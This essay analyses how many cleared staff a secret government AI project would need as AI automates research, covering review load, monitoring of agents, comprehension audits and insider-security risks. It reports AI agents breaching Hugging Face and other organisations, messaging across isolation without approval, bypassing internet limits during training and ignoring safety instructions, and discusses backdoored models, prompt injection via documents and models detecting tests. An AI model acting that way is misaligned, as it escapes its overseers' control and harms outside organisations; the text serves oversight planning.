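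Refusals and failed clearances would also matter more. A project that needs 1,000 interchangeable researchers can approach 1,250 people and accept that a fifth will drop out. This doesn't work for ten specialized jobs that few people can do. The table shows the chance of filling all ten, assuming candidates' outcomes are independent.

| Suitable candidates for each job | Each has an 80% chance of joining and being cleared | Each has a 50% chance |
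|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 66% | 6% |
| 3 | 92% | 26% |
| 5 | More than 99% | 73% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the lower chance is plausible because many leading researchers come from abroad. Five candidates for each of ten jobs would be 50 people, a third of the critical group if it has about 150 members. The real odds could be worse, because colleagues at one company might refuse together, for instance to protest military work.

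Clearances are cheap, so the government could clear several candidates for every job, but it would still be limited by the supply of suitable people. A person who knew no one else could do the job could demand a high salary, a say in how the government uses the model, or exemption from some of the monitoring. A resignation midway through the project would do as much damage as a refusal to join at the start.

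A Limited Access Authorization would not help here, because a research leader has to see the whole design. The project could instead ask an uncleared outside expert, but questions vague enough to hide what it was working on would get less useful answers.

Automation might also shrink the supply of future leaders. People usually develop taste by running experiments and seeing which of their guesses were wrong, and agents now do much of that work. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who are no longer hands-on could lose their detailed understanding of the systems. A project that lasted a few years could probably rely on people who had already developed taste, but a permanent one would have to train their successors.

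### The case that the need will not last

AI systems may learn research taste the way people do, from many experiments, which they can run much faster than people can. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Labs may not be training models for this skill directly yet. If they did, they could use the records of their own past experiments, including failures that never appear in published papers.

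The models' final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of a speedup. So models' ability to reach a good result with little computing has improved faster than their ability to go beyond it. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an entirely new component, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the tasks may give little reason to invent something.

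Kirgis and colleagues point to another way models might learn to do open-ended research. If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, a lab could use its verdicts to train agents. In their study, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted their two papers, though one of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record as the agents' own.

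A project might also make up for poor taste by running more experiments. Anthropic's agents tried about 150 methods for each problem, training each method for half an hour. This approach works if trials take little compute and the score is reliable. A project could not try 150 versions of an experiment that occupied thousands of chips for days, and small trials cannot always replace it.

Adding agents without adding experiments seems to help less. Zhong and colleagues found that the performance of agent populations up to 17 times larger still leveled off well below the human standard. Making each agent think longer may work better. When Jaffe and Sherburn forced Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, although the gain could have been due to chance.

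Taste could also arrive soon after automated coding. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into the AI Futures Model and kept Kokotajlo's August 2026 values for everything else. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The share of simulations in which better taste alone made each doubling of AI ability faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that models are improving at choosing problems, which their test did not measure, as fast as at designing experiments.

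They also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-sustaining acceleration. If AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people, the acceleration sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, it sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The result for most of the range therefore assumes that human researchers are already unnecessary.

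How much taste a project needs also depends on its aim. A government trying to match a company's existing model would know the goal was achievable and could score its progress against that model, and agents do well on problems of this kind. If it wanted to get ahead of every company, it would have to choose among untried directions and would need the scarce people with research taste much more.

### What evidence would help decide

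Existing tests cover either small problems with clear scores or a handful of open-ended ones, but a secret project would have large, open-ended problems. The following results would be more informative.

| Question | Evidence that a few leaders will stay essential | Evidence that AI will soon replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Can newer agents answer open-ended research questions? | Original authors keep rejecting the work across many papers | Reviewers who don't know the origin accept it about as often as human work |
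| Does a leading researcher's guidance help agents? | Runs that start from a frontier-lab leader's idea do clearly better | They do no better, as with Anthropic's 28 researchers |
| Does skill on small tasks carry over to large ones? | Agents waste large experiments that experienced people would have avoided | Agents match experts when each experiment uses thousands of chips |
| Do labs trust agents to choose the research? | People keep control of research agendas and budgets even after agents do nearly all the coding | Labs hand over these decisions and results improve |
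| Whom do labs compete to hire? | Pay for senior researchers keeps rising as junior hiring falls | Labs stop paying much more for senior researchers |

The question about a leading researcher's guidance would be the easiest to settle, because Anthropic has already built the test and would need to repeat it with more senior people and harder problems. The labs could answer the question about large experiments from their own records, but they have little reason to publish the results. An agency that supervised the labs could ask for those results before deciding who should get a security clearance.

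## How many people are needed to oversee AI researchers

The staffing formula included people who check the AI systems' work, using 10% as a placeholder for the review load. A project also needs people to watch what its agents do, judge whether each new model is safe, and hold its leaders to account. These jobs require different skills and different access to the project's secrets.

| Task | Who could do it | What they would have to see |
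|---|---|---|
| Checking results | Researchers and engineers who could have done the work themselves | Code, data and results in their own compartment |
| Watching agents | Security engineers who know how AI agents misbehave | Activity logs from every compartment where agents work |
| Judging a new model | Evaluators and AI safety researchers, with weapons or hacking specialists for some tests | The model and the way the project trained it |
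| Holding leaders to account | Board members, auditors and inspectors who do not report to those leaders | Major decisions, safety reports and staff complaints |

Everyone in the table would probably need a TS/SCI clearance. A reviewer could work within one compartment, but the other overseers would need much broader access and would know more of the project's secrets than most of its researchers do.

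A small project might assign several of these jobs to one person. This would work for some combinations, but a researcher cannot independently audit her own experiments, and an auditor whose career depends on the project's director would find it hard to challenge the director.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues say that an organization has oversight of AI research to the extent that its people understand the work and use that understanding to control it, for example by catching errors. The oversight gap is the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight people achieve. An organization with the staff and tools for good oversight can still fall short if it skips reviews to save time or money.

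Automation can widen the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people do, and they may make more mistakes. If they speed up progress, each decision also matters more, because the next model could be a bigger jump in ability. A company that cuts researchers also has fewer people to review the work, and those who remain may find the results harder to follow.

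Automation can also narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. Agents leave detailed records, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI tools may find errors more cheaply than people, and better systems may make fewer errors.

The researchers a classified project hopes to do without are also its reviewers. If the project uses all the time that automation saves to shrink its staff, the remaining staff will have no more time for oversight than before.

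Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. Six of them bear most directly on oversight.

| Metric | What a project would record | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in major decisions | How far AI influenced choices such as launching a training run | Among the easiest to start |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI work | Among the easiest to start |
| Permission lists | Actions that agents may take without human approval | Among the easiest to start |
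| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehavior | Somewhat more |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects found in AI work, sorted by how closely people had reviewed it | The most |
| Oversight red-teaming | The share of staged sabotage attempts that the project's safeguards catch | Needs a realistic copy of the project's systems |

The retrospectives would help most in deciding how many reviewers to clear. If closely reviewed code had as many defects as code that people had barely read, the project could stop some of the reviews. If it had far fewer, the project would have a reason to clear more reviewers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, and a classified project could report its own to a few cleared officials.

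### Review when output doubles

Some of the best evidence on review load comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of an ordinary mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before the company merges them.

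| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without a comment. To keep commenting on 39% of pull requests, reviewers would have had to comment on almost 1.9 times as many as they did.

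Quality did not visibly decline. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The figures are much weaker evidence that anyone examined the changes carefully. A lenient reviewer approves both good and bad code, so the merge rate could stay steady even if reviewers checked less carefully. Developers undo only the changes whose faults they notice, and the measures miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. Faults in research may also be harder to catch, because customers complain about a broken product, but there may be no complaints about a bug that makes an experiment look successful.

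Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers may have caught enough errors to replace it. In either case, a classified project could get by with little human review. He and colleagues counted reviews, not the hours people spent on them, so their data cannot replace the 10% placeholder.

Other studies disagree about how much effort each AI-written change takes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but they found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agents' changes were merged faster than people's, but this comparison does not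 adjust for the type of change.

Developers also choose which AI-written changes to review. Among projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions* found that 69% of agents' changes to tests received no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A classified project could similarly reduce its review load by reserving its reviewers for the riskiest work. Skipping review of tests is questionable, however, because a faulty test can hide faults in the program it checks.

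*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports interviews with 24 developers who review a lot of code. They blamed their heavier review burden on more and larger changes, lower-quality code, and people who took too little care with their own submissions. A company can respond by asking more of its engineers to review, but a classified project would have to get new reviewers cleared first.

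### Whether people still understand the work

A reviewer who does not understand a change cannot judge it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects signs that lab staff understand less than they used to. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", said that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first produced, and thought people were still reading the code a generation or so earlier. These are individual remarks, and other teams may be more careful.

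Bodkin and colleagues also measured review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. But the number of review comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of its early-2024 level for those changes and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use.

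Part of the fall may only reflect AI writing longer programs. Some AI-written code also went undetected, and volunteers on public projects work differently from staff at a frontier lab. But the pattern resembles He and colleagues' finding that people approved more and said less.

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits, in which independent experts choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much like a thesis defense. Those people may not use AI to answer. If none of them can explain an important part of the work, the lab must stop releasing anything that depends on that part until one of them can. No one has tried this at a frontier lab.

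The number of audits needed depends on how rare a problem the auditors want to find. If a share f of a project's work would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

If each audit takes two experts two weeks, 17 audits a quarter would need five or six auditors, and 90 would need about 28. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the project, so halving the research staff would not halve the number of auditors. The auditors would also have to know enough to question leading researchers, so the project would need the same scarce people for both auditing and research.

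### AI systems as overseers

AI could also do some of the overseeing. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI systems took on reviews that people had no time for. Developers interviewed for *Level Up!* said AI review improved speed and quality, and they used it to understand changes and decide where to look first. If AI reviewers cut the human review load from 30% to 10%, a project in which AI did 95% of the work would need fewer than half as many researchers as it would at 30%.

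AI help is even more valuable for watching agents, because no staff could read everything that thousands of them do. Suppose a monitoring system reads the logs of 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic runs, and a person needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm. Dismissing a day's false alarms would take more than 300 people if the system raised one per agent, but only about three if it raised one per hundred agents. The number of watchers a project needs may therefore depend mostly on how accurate its monitoring system is.

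Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which makes them easier to monitor because people or monitoring systems can look for signs of a bad plan as well as bad actions. Chan and colleagues count this as one reason that AI work could be easier to audit than human work, but they warn that models can write misleading reasoning or invent a justification for a choice after making it. If written reasoning becomes less reliable, monitors will have to rely on the agents' actions, and people will probably have to investigate more cases.

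Shared flaws also limit how much AI reviewers can reduce the need for staff. A copy of the model that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes. Suppose a fifth of the mistakes are of a kind the model cannot recognize, and each copy misses a tenth of the others at random. One AI reviewer would miss 28% of all mistakes, two would miss about 21%, and adding more copies could never bring the share below 20%. Adding a human who misses half of all mistakes to a single AI reviewer would bring it down to 14%.

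These numbers are illustrative, and no one knows the true overlap. A project could reduce the overlap by using another company's model as the reviewer, though companies train their models on much of the same material. AI reviewers may also have less influence than human reviewers. In *Human-AI Synergy*, 85–87% of the reviews that AI agents began ended after the first comment, and discussions involving AI agents led to code changes less often than discussions among people.

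The project also needs a reason to trust its AI overseer, and a second AI system that it trusts no more than the first cannot provide one. In 2024 a group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, drew on a two-day workshop of 20 specialists to work out what that approval should involve. They say that developers themselves must understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and should not rely on AI to assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust that AI.

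Clymer and colleagues want this in place by the time AI automates most research, which they define as the point when a lab would lose more by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI may not be far from that point, judging by the share of their teams its researchers would give up to keep the best agents.

A project could build trust in its AI overseer by staging sabotage and recording how often the overseer catches it, the form of red-teaming that Chan and colleagues propose. But a test system is never quite like the real one, and models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Someone also has to understand the monitoring software, which AI may have written. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier lab using, in its real work, the methods researchers have devised for supervising AI systems more capable than people.

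Some developers would fully automate AI research, with no human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues cite a startup called Recursive and a research plan by Lu and others. Both acknowledge that making such research safe is an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, AI can reduce the number of people needed to check results and watch agents, but it does much less to reduce the number needed to decide whether to trust the systems.

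### A board, auditors and a speed limit

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes safeguards for a project under direct US government control, without taking a position on whether such a project is wise. The safeguards would make the project safer, but nearly all of them would require more people with security clearances.

The most important oversight body would be a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or forbid training a much larger model or using a new model inside the project. Before each step, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe for a particular use. The most consequential decisions would require more than a simple majority. In the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee on atomic policy,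 but their recommendations were not binding.

One of her models is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has five commissioners and nearly 3,000 employees, who oversee 54 power plants. An AI board would supervise a single project and could make the main decisions itself, so it would need far fewer staff. But five people could not check a long safety case for a frontier model by themselves, and they would not be independent if they relied on the project's own researchers to explain it.

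Hastings-Woodhouse also wants two separate teams below the board. An internal audit team would check whether the project follows its safety rules and whether those rules work, perhaps under an inspector general, an official with legal power to demand records. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each major step. She would keep this team apart from the people who manage the risks, since those people might be tempted to underestimate them.

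She suggests recruiting board members and auditors from organizations such as METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks outside the labs. These organizations are small, and a government project would also want their staff as evaluators. She warns against filling the remaining positions with other published AI researchers, many of whom know little about catastrophic risks.

In an emergency, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague. Senior staff would take turns in this role and avoid interacting with the model while on duty, in case it tried to talk them out of stopping the run. Keeping someone on duty at all hours would take about five people.

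Her last safeguard is a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the research. She reasons that a 30-fold speedup could require 30 times as many hours of review, or more. In the staffing example, the 80 people who check AI work would become 2,400. The same arithmetic gives the highest speed that a fixed number of reviewers can handle:

maximum speed = reviewers ÷ (N × r × a)

With 200 reviewers, N = 1,000, a review load of 10% and AI doing 80% of the work, the project could run at 2.5 times today's speed. With a review load of 30%, it would run slower than it does today. Enforcing the limit would take few people, but leaders who wanted to go faster would first have to get security clearances for more reviewers.

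The speedup would also be hard to measure. METR could only place the speedup at Anthropic between 1.5 and 2.8 times, so a project with a twofold limit might not know whether it was well under or well over that limit.

There are less rigid ways to slow down. Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encouraging any company that crosses one to move staff and chips into safety work or into applying existing AI. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal to require developers to wait before using a new model for AI research. A wait would give the same number of reviewers more time, so a project could keep its staff small by accepting slower progress.

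The table gives a rough count for the example project at today's speed. All the assumptions are illustrative.

| Job | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Checking results | AI does 80% of the work, with a review load of 10% | 80 |
| Watching agents | 30,000 agents, with one five-minute false alarm a day for every ten | About 30 |
| Judging model safety | A few dozen evaluators and risk monitors | 40 |
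| Auditing | 17 comprehension audits a quarter | 6 |
| Board | Five members with three technical staff each | 20 |

The formula already includes the 80 people who check results. Adding the other 96 raises the example project from 280 people to 376. If AI did all the research, the formula would leave 100 people, and adding the same 96 would nearly double the total to 196. Because the number of these jobs is fixed, they make up a larger share of the staff as AI takes over more of the research.

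### A few dozen judges

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a secret project would have too few people judging safety. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for ensuring that the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would admit few outside experts, because each could leak information. He thinks the most likely result is a system that is more capable than people and has goals its makers did not intend, while the few people in charge believe it is safe.

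Kokotajlo's figure is a guess, but it is plausible, because a classified project would have only those safety specialists who agreed to join and could get a clearance. He had in mind a company working secretly with the White House, and a project that was secret by law could be even more closed.

The number of experts judging the research matters most for flaws that are hard to spot. If each expert had a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw, 36 experts working independently would have about a 30% chance of finding it between them, while 1,000 would almost certainly find it. Colleagues in one secret facility would share training, data and assumptions, so their combined chance would be lower. Outside experts would probably have less access and so a smaller chance each, but they would be less likely to share the insiders' blind spots.

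Kokotajlo compares the problem to the Manhattan Project physicists' worry that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. A small group did the calculations and correctly concluded that it would not. The comparison also counts somewhat against him, since it shows that a few well-informed people can get such a question right. But the physicists could calculate from well-tested laws, and no comparable laws exist for predicting what goals an AI system will develop in training.

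More judges would not help if leaders could ignore them. Many Manhattan Project scientists opposed using the bomb on Japan and said so in a report and a petition, but they did not change the decision. A board that could stop a training run could do more than a larger group that could only advise, although it would still depend on the judges for information.

Kokotajlo's remedy is to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models that a company uses internally, and to publish the safety case for comment, while keeping the model weights secret. He once thought openness would make the race more dangerous, but he now expects rivals to race regardless and China to learn most of what matters through spying. A classified project could not offer that access without giving up much of its secrecy, but it might be able to publish parts of its safety case, which people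 without clearances could then read.

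## Security risks of relying on AI workers

When AI does 80% of its research, the example project needs 376 people, including those who check and oversee the AI systems, instead of 1,000 researchers. The smaller team gives a foreign intelligence service fewer people to bribe or threaten. But the team works alongside thousands of AI agents, which handle the same secrets and could do damage on their own or with a spy's help.

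| Risk | 1,000 researchers and no agents | 376 people and thousands of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery and coercion | Many targets, each with limited access | Fewer targets, many with broad access |
| Careless talk | Many people who could let something slip | Fewer people, but complete written records of the work |
| Workers exceeding their instructions | Usually one person at a time | Possibly hundreds of agents at once |
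| A weakness that all workers share | Unlikely | Likely if the agents run on one model |
| Tampering | Affects people's tools | Affects the tools and the workers |
| Theft of model weights | A rival gains a product | A rival gains a product and most of a research staff |

### Bribery, coercion and careless talk

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI documents on behalf of China, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Prosecutors had accused him of copying more than 1,000 files to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with two Chinese companies, one of which he founded (EIN Presswire, *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*). The files described the chips and software that Google's data centers use to train large models.

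Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. Three days after Ding resigned, and more than a year and a half after the copying began, Google learned that he was presenting himself as the head of one of the companies.

The second case has not gone to trial. On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen with permanent US residence, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. Prosecutors allege that he hid a thumb-sized recorder in a conference room where OpenAI's leaders met and briefed government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The recorder's main part sells for $24. OpenAI says it has no sign that he improperly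 accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

He has pleaded not guilty. A week before a November 24 hearing, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer and recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, from one of his devices. The judge released him on bail and said there was "no spy story" at present, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

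An earlier court filing alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit the Saudi engineer held in the OpenAI case for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both. In 2022, a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics on the platform.

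Neither the Google engineer nor the OpenAI engineer was a US citizen, so neither could have held a security clearance, and their cases are better evidence about commercial labs than about a classified AI project. Still, clearances do not stop every insider from stealing secrets. After Edward Snowden, a cleared contractor, took secret files from the National Security Agency, the agency began treating every employee as a possible risk.

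AI agents have no careers to advance or relatives to protect, which matters most for coercion. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Chinese officials typically begin coercing a target by limiting healthcare or job opportunities for the target's relatives in China. They can go on to seize property, imprison family members and intimidate the target in the United States.

Careless talk is harder to prevent, because some of the most valuable secrets are short enough to share in conversation, which network controls cannot stop. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea about algorithms could let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. As support, they cite three fairly simple techniques that the Chinese company DeepSeek published, which by their account made its training more than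 ten times as efficient. The ten-minute figure is an opinion from interviews, and a rival would still need skilled people and chips to use the idea.

A spy can gain valuable information without stealing a technical idea. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, told Fox News Digital that someone could learn a great deal from a company's plans and the names of its partners, Mint reports. Agents do not attend dinners, but people would still decide a project's plans, so automating the researchers' work would not remove this risk. The recorder in the OpenAI case was allegedly in a room for executives.

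### How much a smaller staff helps

The security benefit of using fewer people depends on how rare spies are. If each of n people independently has a chance p of passing secrets to a foreign state during the project, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per person | 1,000 people | 376 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 31% |
| 1% | More than 99.9% | 98% |

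These probabilities are illustrative. A small staff helps a lot if vetting already makes spies very rare, but hardly at all if one person in a hundred would betray the project.

The damage also depends on what each person can see. Cutting the team from 1,000 people to 376 reduces the expected loss only if the average person has access to less than about 2.7 times as much secret material as before. Research leaders in the smaller team direct more of the work, and many overseers can look into every compartment, so broader access could cancel much of the benefit.

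AI tools also make each remaining insider more dangerous. According to a court filing in the OpenAI case, the engineer used an AI tool for employees to find out which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. OpenAI has kept most of its code in a single shared repository, and former employees worried that anyone with access could see details of projects they didn't work on. The repository's size and complexity once gave it some protection, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere, behind strict controls. AI can also help catch insiders, and OpenAI says it used AI to identify the suspect.

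### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent that writes code, starts training runs and repairs failures needs access to a large part of a project's systems. If it goes beyond its instructions, it can misuse that access much faster than a person could.

Specialists now treat the use of AI workers as a distinct security problem. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues interviewed more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts and asked participants to rank areas for work. Detailed rules about what agents may do ranked third in importance, and studying how an AI system might attack the computers it runs on ranked fifth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell related services, although independent reviewers examined the paper for bias.

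In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

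For a secure site, the unauthorized messages may matter more than the break-in. Compartments protect secrets only if workers in one cannot pass information to workers in another. If agents from different compartments run on shared computers and find a way to communicate, they could combine information that no single employee is allowed to see.

A classified site might also take longer to notice an attack by its own AI agents. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI determined on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face was an independent company with its own reasons to investigate and disclose the attack. Inside a classified site, the victim would be another part of the same project, and its managers might keep quiet.

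Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during security tests that its staff had set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests dated back to April. A site with no outside connection would have kept these attacks inside despite the setup errors. But a similar mistake within the site could give an agent access to a real training system when its operators thought it was working on a copy. Test systems would therefore need separate hardware, and someone other than the test's builder would have to check the setup.

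In September, OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the decision to an agent that got around limits on its internet access during a training run on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents' probing of government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

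The pause illustrates a risk of replacing people with agents. A project can dismiss one dishonest engineer and keep working, but if it no longer trusts a model, it may have to stop every agent that runs on it. In the staffing example, 280 researchers without their agents could do at most 28% of the work. If AI had been doing 95% of the work, the remaining 145 researchers could do no more than about 15%. The project could switch to an older model, as OpenAI did when it moved Astra into a more secure environment, or keep extra researchers in reserve, which would make the reduction in staff smaller.

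The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches happened during tests of hacking ability, so agents doing ordinary research may pose less risk than these incidents suggest. The September incident is stronger evidence of that risk because it happened during training, and OpenAI had already found in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The problem also extends beyond American models. According to Mint, the AI security company Irregular reported that a model from the Chinese company Z.AI repeatedly ignored safety instructions in tests.

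### One weakness in thousands of workers

If a spy finds a way to manipulate one AI agent, the same method may work on every agent that runs on the same model, whereas bribing an engineer gains the spy only that engineer.

A project with 1,000 people who each have a 0.1% chance of becoming a spy would have about one spy on average. But if there is a 0.1% chance that an adversary knows how to control the project's model, the project will most likely have no compromised agents, but it could have 30,000. Managers who are used to catching one traitor at a time might not be prepared for that many at once.

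Shared weaknesses also undermine some standard safeguards. The NSA now requires two authorized people to approve certain sensitive actions. If 1% of staff would approve a theft and the thief cannot choose the two people, the chance that both would approve is one in 10,000. But copies of a model share its flaws. If there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that makes it approve the theft, the chance that every copy approves stays at about 1%, however many must agree.

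A project could require one of the two approvers to be a person. Using another company's model as the second approver would help less if the same adversary had studied both models.

Copies of an AI model do not always behave identically, since each agent receives its own instructions and reads different material. In the Hugging Face attack, about 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part. That is some evidence against the worst case, in which every copy joins in, but the roughly 700 that did attack are still far more than would join any ordinary conspiracy among employees.

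### Tampering with the workers

A classified site has to bring in software, data and probably a model from outside. An adversary who cannot get a spy through vetting might tamper with one of these before it arrives.

| What comes in | How tampering could cause harm | What the project could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns a hidden response to certain inputs | Where the data came from and who changed it |
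| Shared software | Every program that uses it has the same fault | The exact version, before anyone installs it |
| Documents that agents read | An agent treats text in a document as an instruction | What actions the agent may take after reading it |
| A company's finished model | The model behaves normally in tests but differently later | Its behavior in many tests, and who could alter it during training |

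Harris and Harris list coding assistants and their training data among possible routes of attack, and note that attackers have compromised software libraries that leading labs use. Human programmers use these assistants and libraries too, but a person who reads the code has some chance of noticing a problem. Once agents write nearly all the code and people stop reading it, tampering could go unnoticed for much longer.

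A company's finished model is the hardest item in the table to check. If Harris and Harris are right that China has penetrated every American frontier lab, a government that copied such a model would be getting its main workforce from organizations it suspects of harboring spies. It would take the same risk with every new copy, perhaps every month or two.

The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. Reaching the repository does not mean they could change the code, and OpenAI says it has since reduced the risk of similar attacks. Several people familiar with the company also said that it had not regularly reviewed the security of tools that its researchers modified. OpenAI says it now does.

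No foreign state is known to have secretly altered a frontier model. That may mean it has not happened or that nobody has detected it. A project could reduce the risk by training its own model on data it had checked, but it would then need the large research staff it had hoped to avoid.

### Stolen weights as stolen labor

A rival can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the owner may never find out, whereas a lab notices when ten of its researchers leave for a rival. If the model can do research, the rival also gets as many AI researchers as its chips can run, rather than the ten it would gain by hiring.

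Harris and Harris write that stealing a model's weights immediately wipes out its owner's lead in basic training. The thief can also improve the stolen model with the money it saved on training. They consider code and training techniques just as important, but only until AI systems do most of the research. In a highly automated project, the weights would be the most valuable thing to steal.

A rival that stole the model's weights would still face limits. With a tenth as many chips for running agents, it could run only about a tenth as many agents, or 3,000 instead of 30,000. It would also have to rebuild the tools and instructions that make the model useful for research. The stolen model would soon be out of date, though the rival could partly make up for this by using it to develop a successor.

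Model weights are easier to guard than ideas. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) explains that a large model's weights can take up terabytes and that someone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. A site can slow the copying by limiting how much data leaves its network. At one gigabyte a day, a two-terabyte model would take about five and a half years to smuggle out. A thief could still carry the weights out on a drive, so guards would also have to control portable devices.

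The best security argument for automating research in a classified project is that it moves some of the project's value from researchers' heads, where it is hard to protect, into a large file of model weights that guards and network engineers can watch. This argument is strongest once AI does most of the research. Until then, the project would have to protect both the weights and the people who know how to train the next model.

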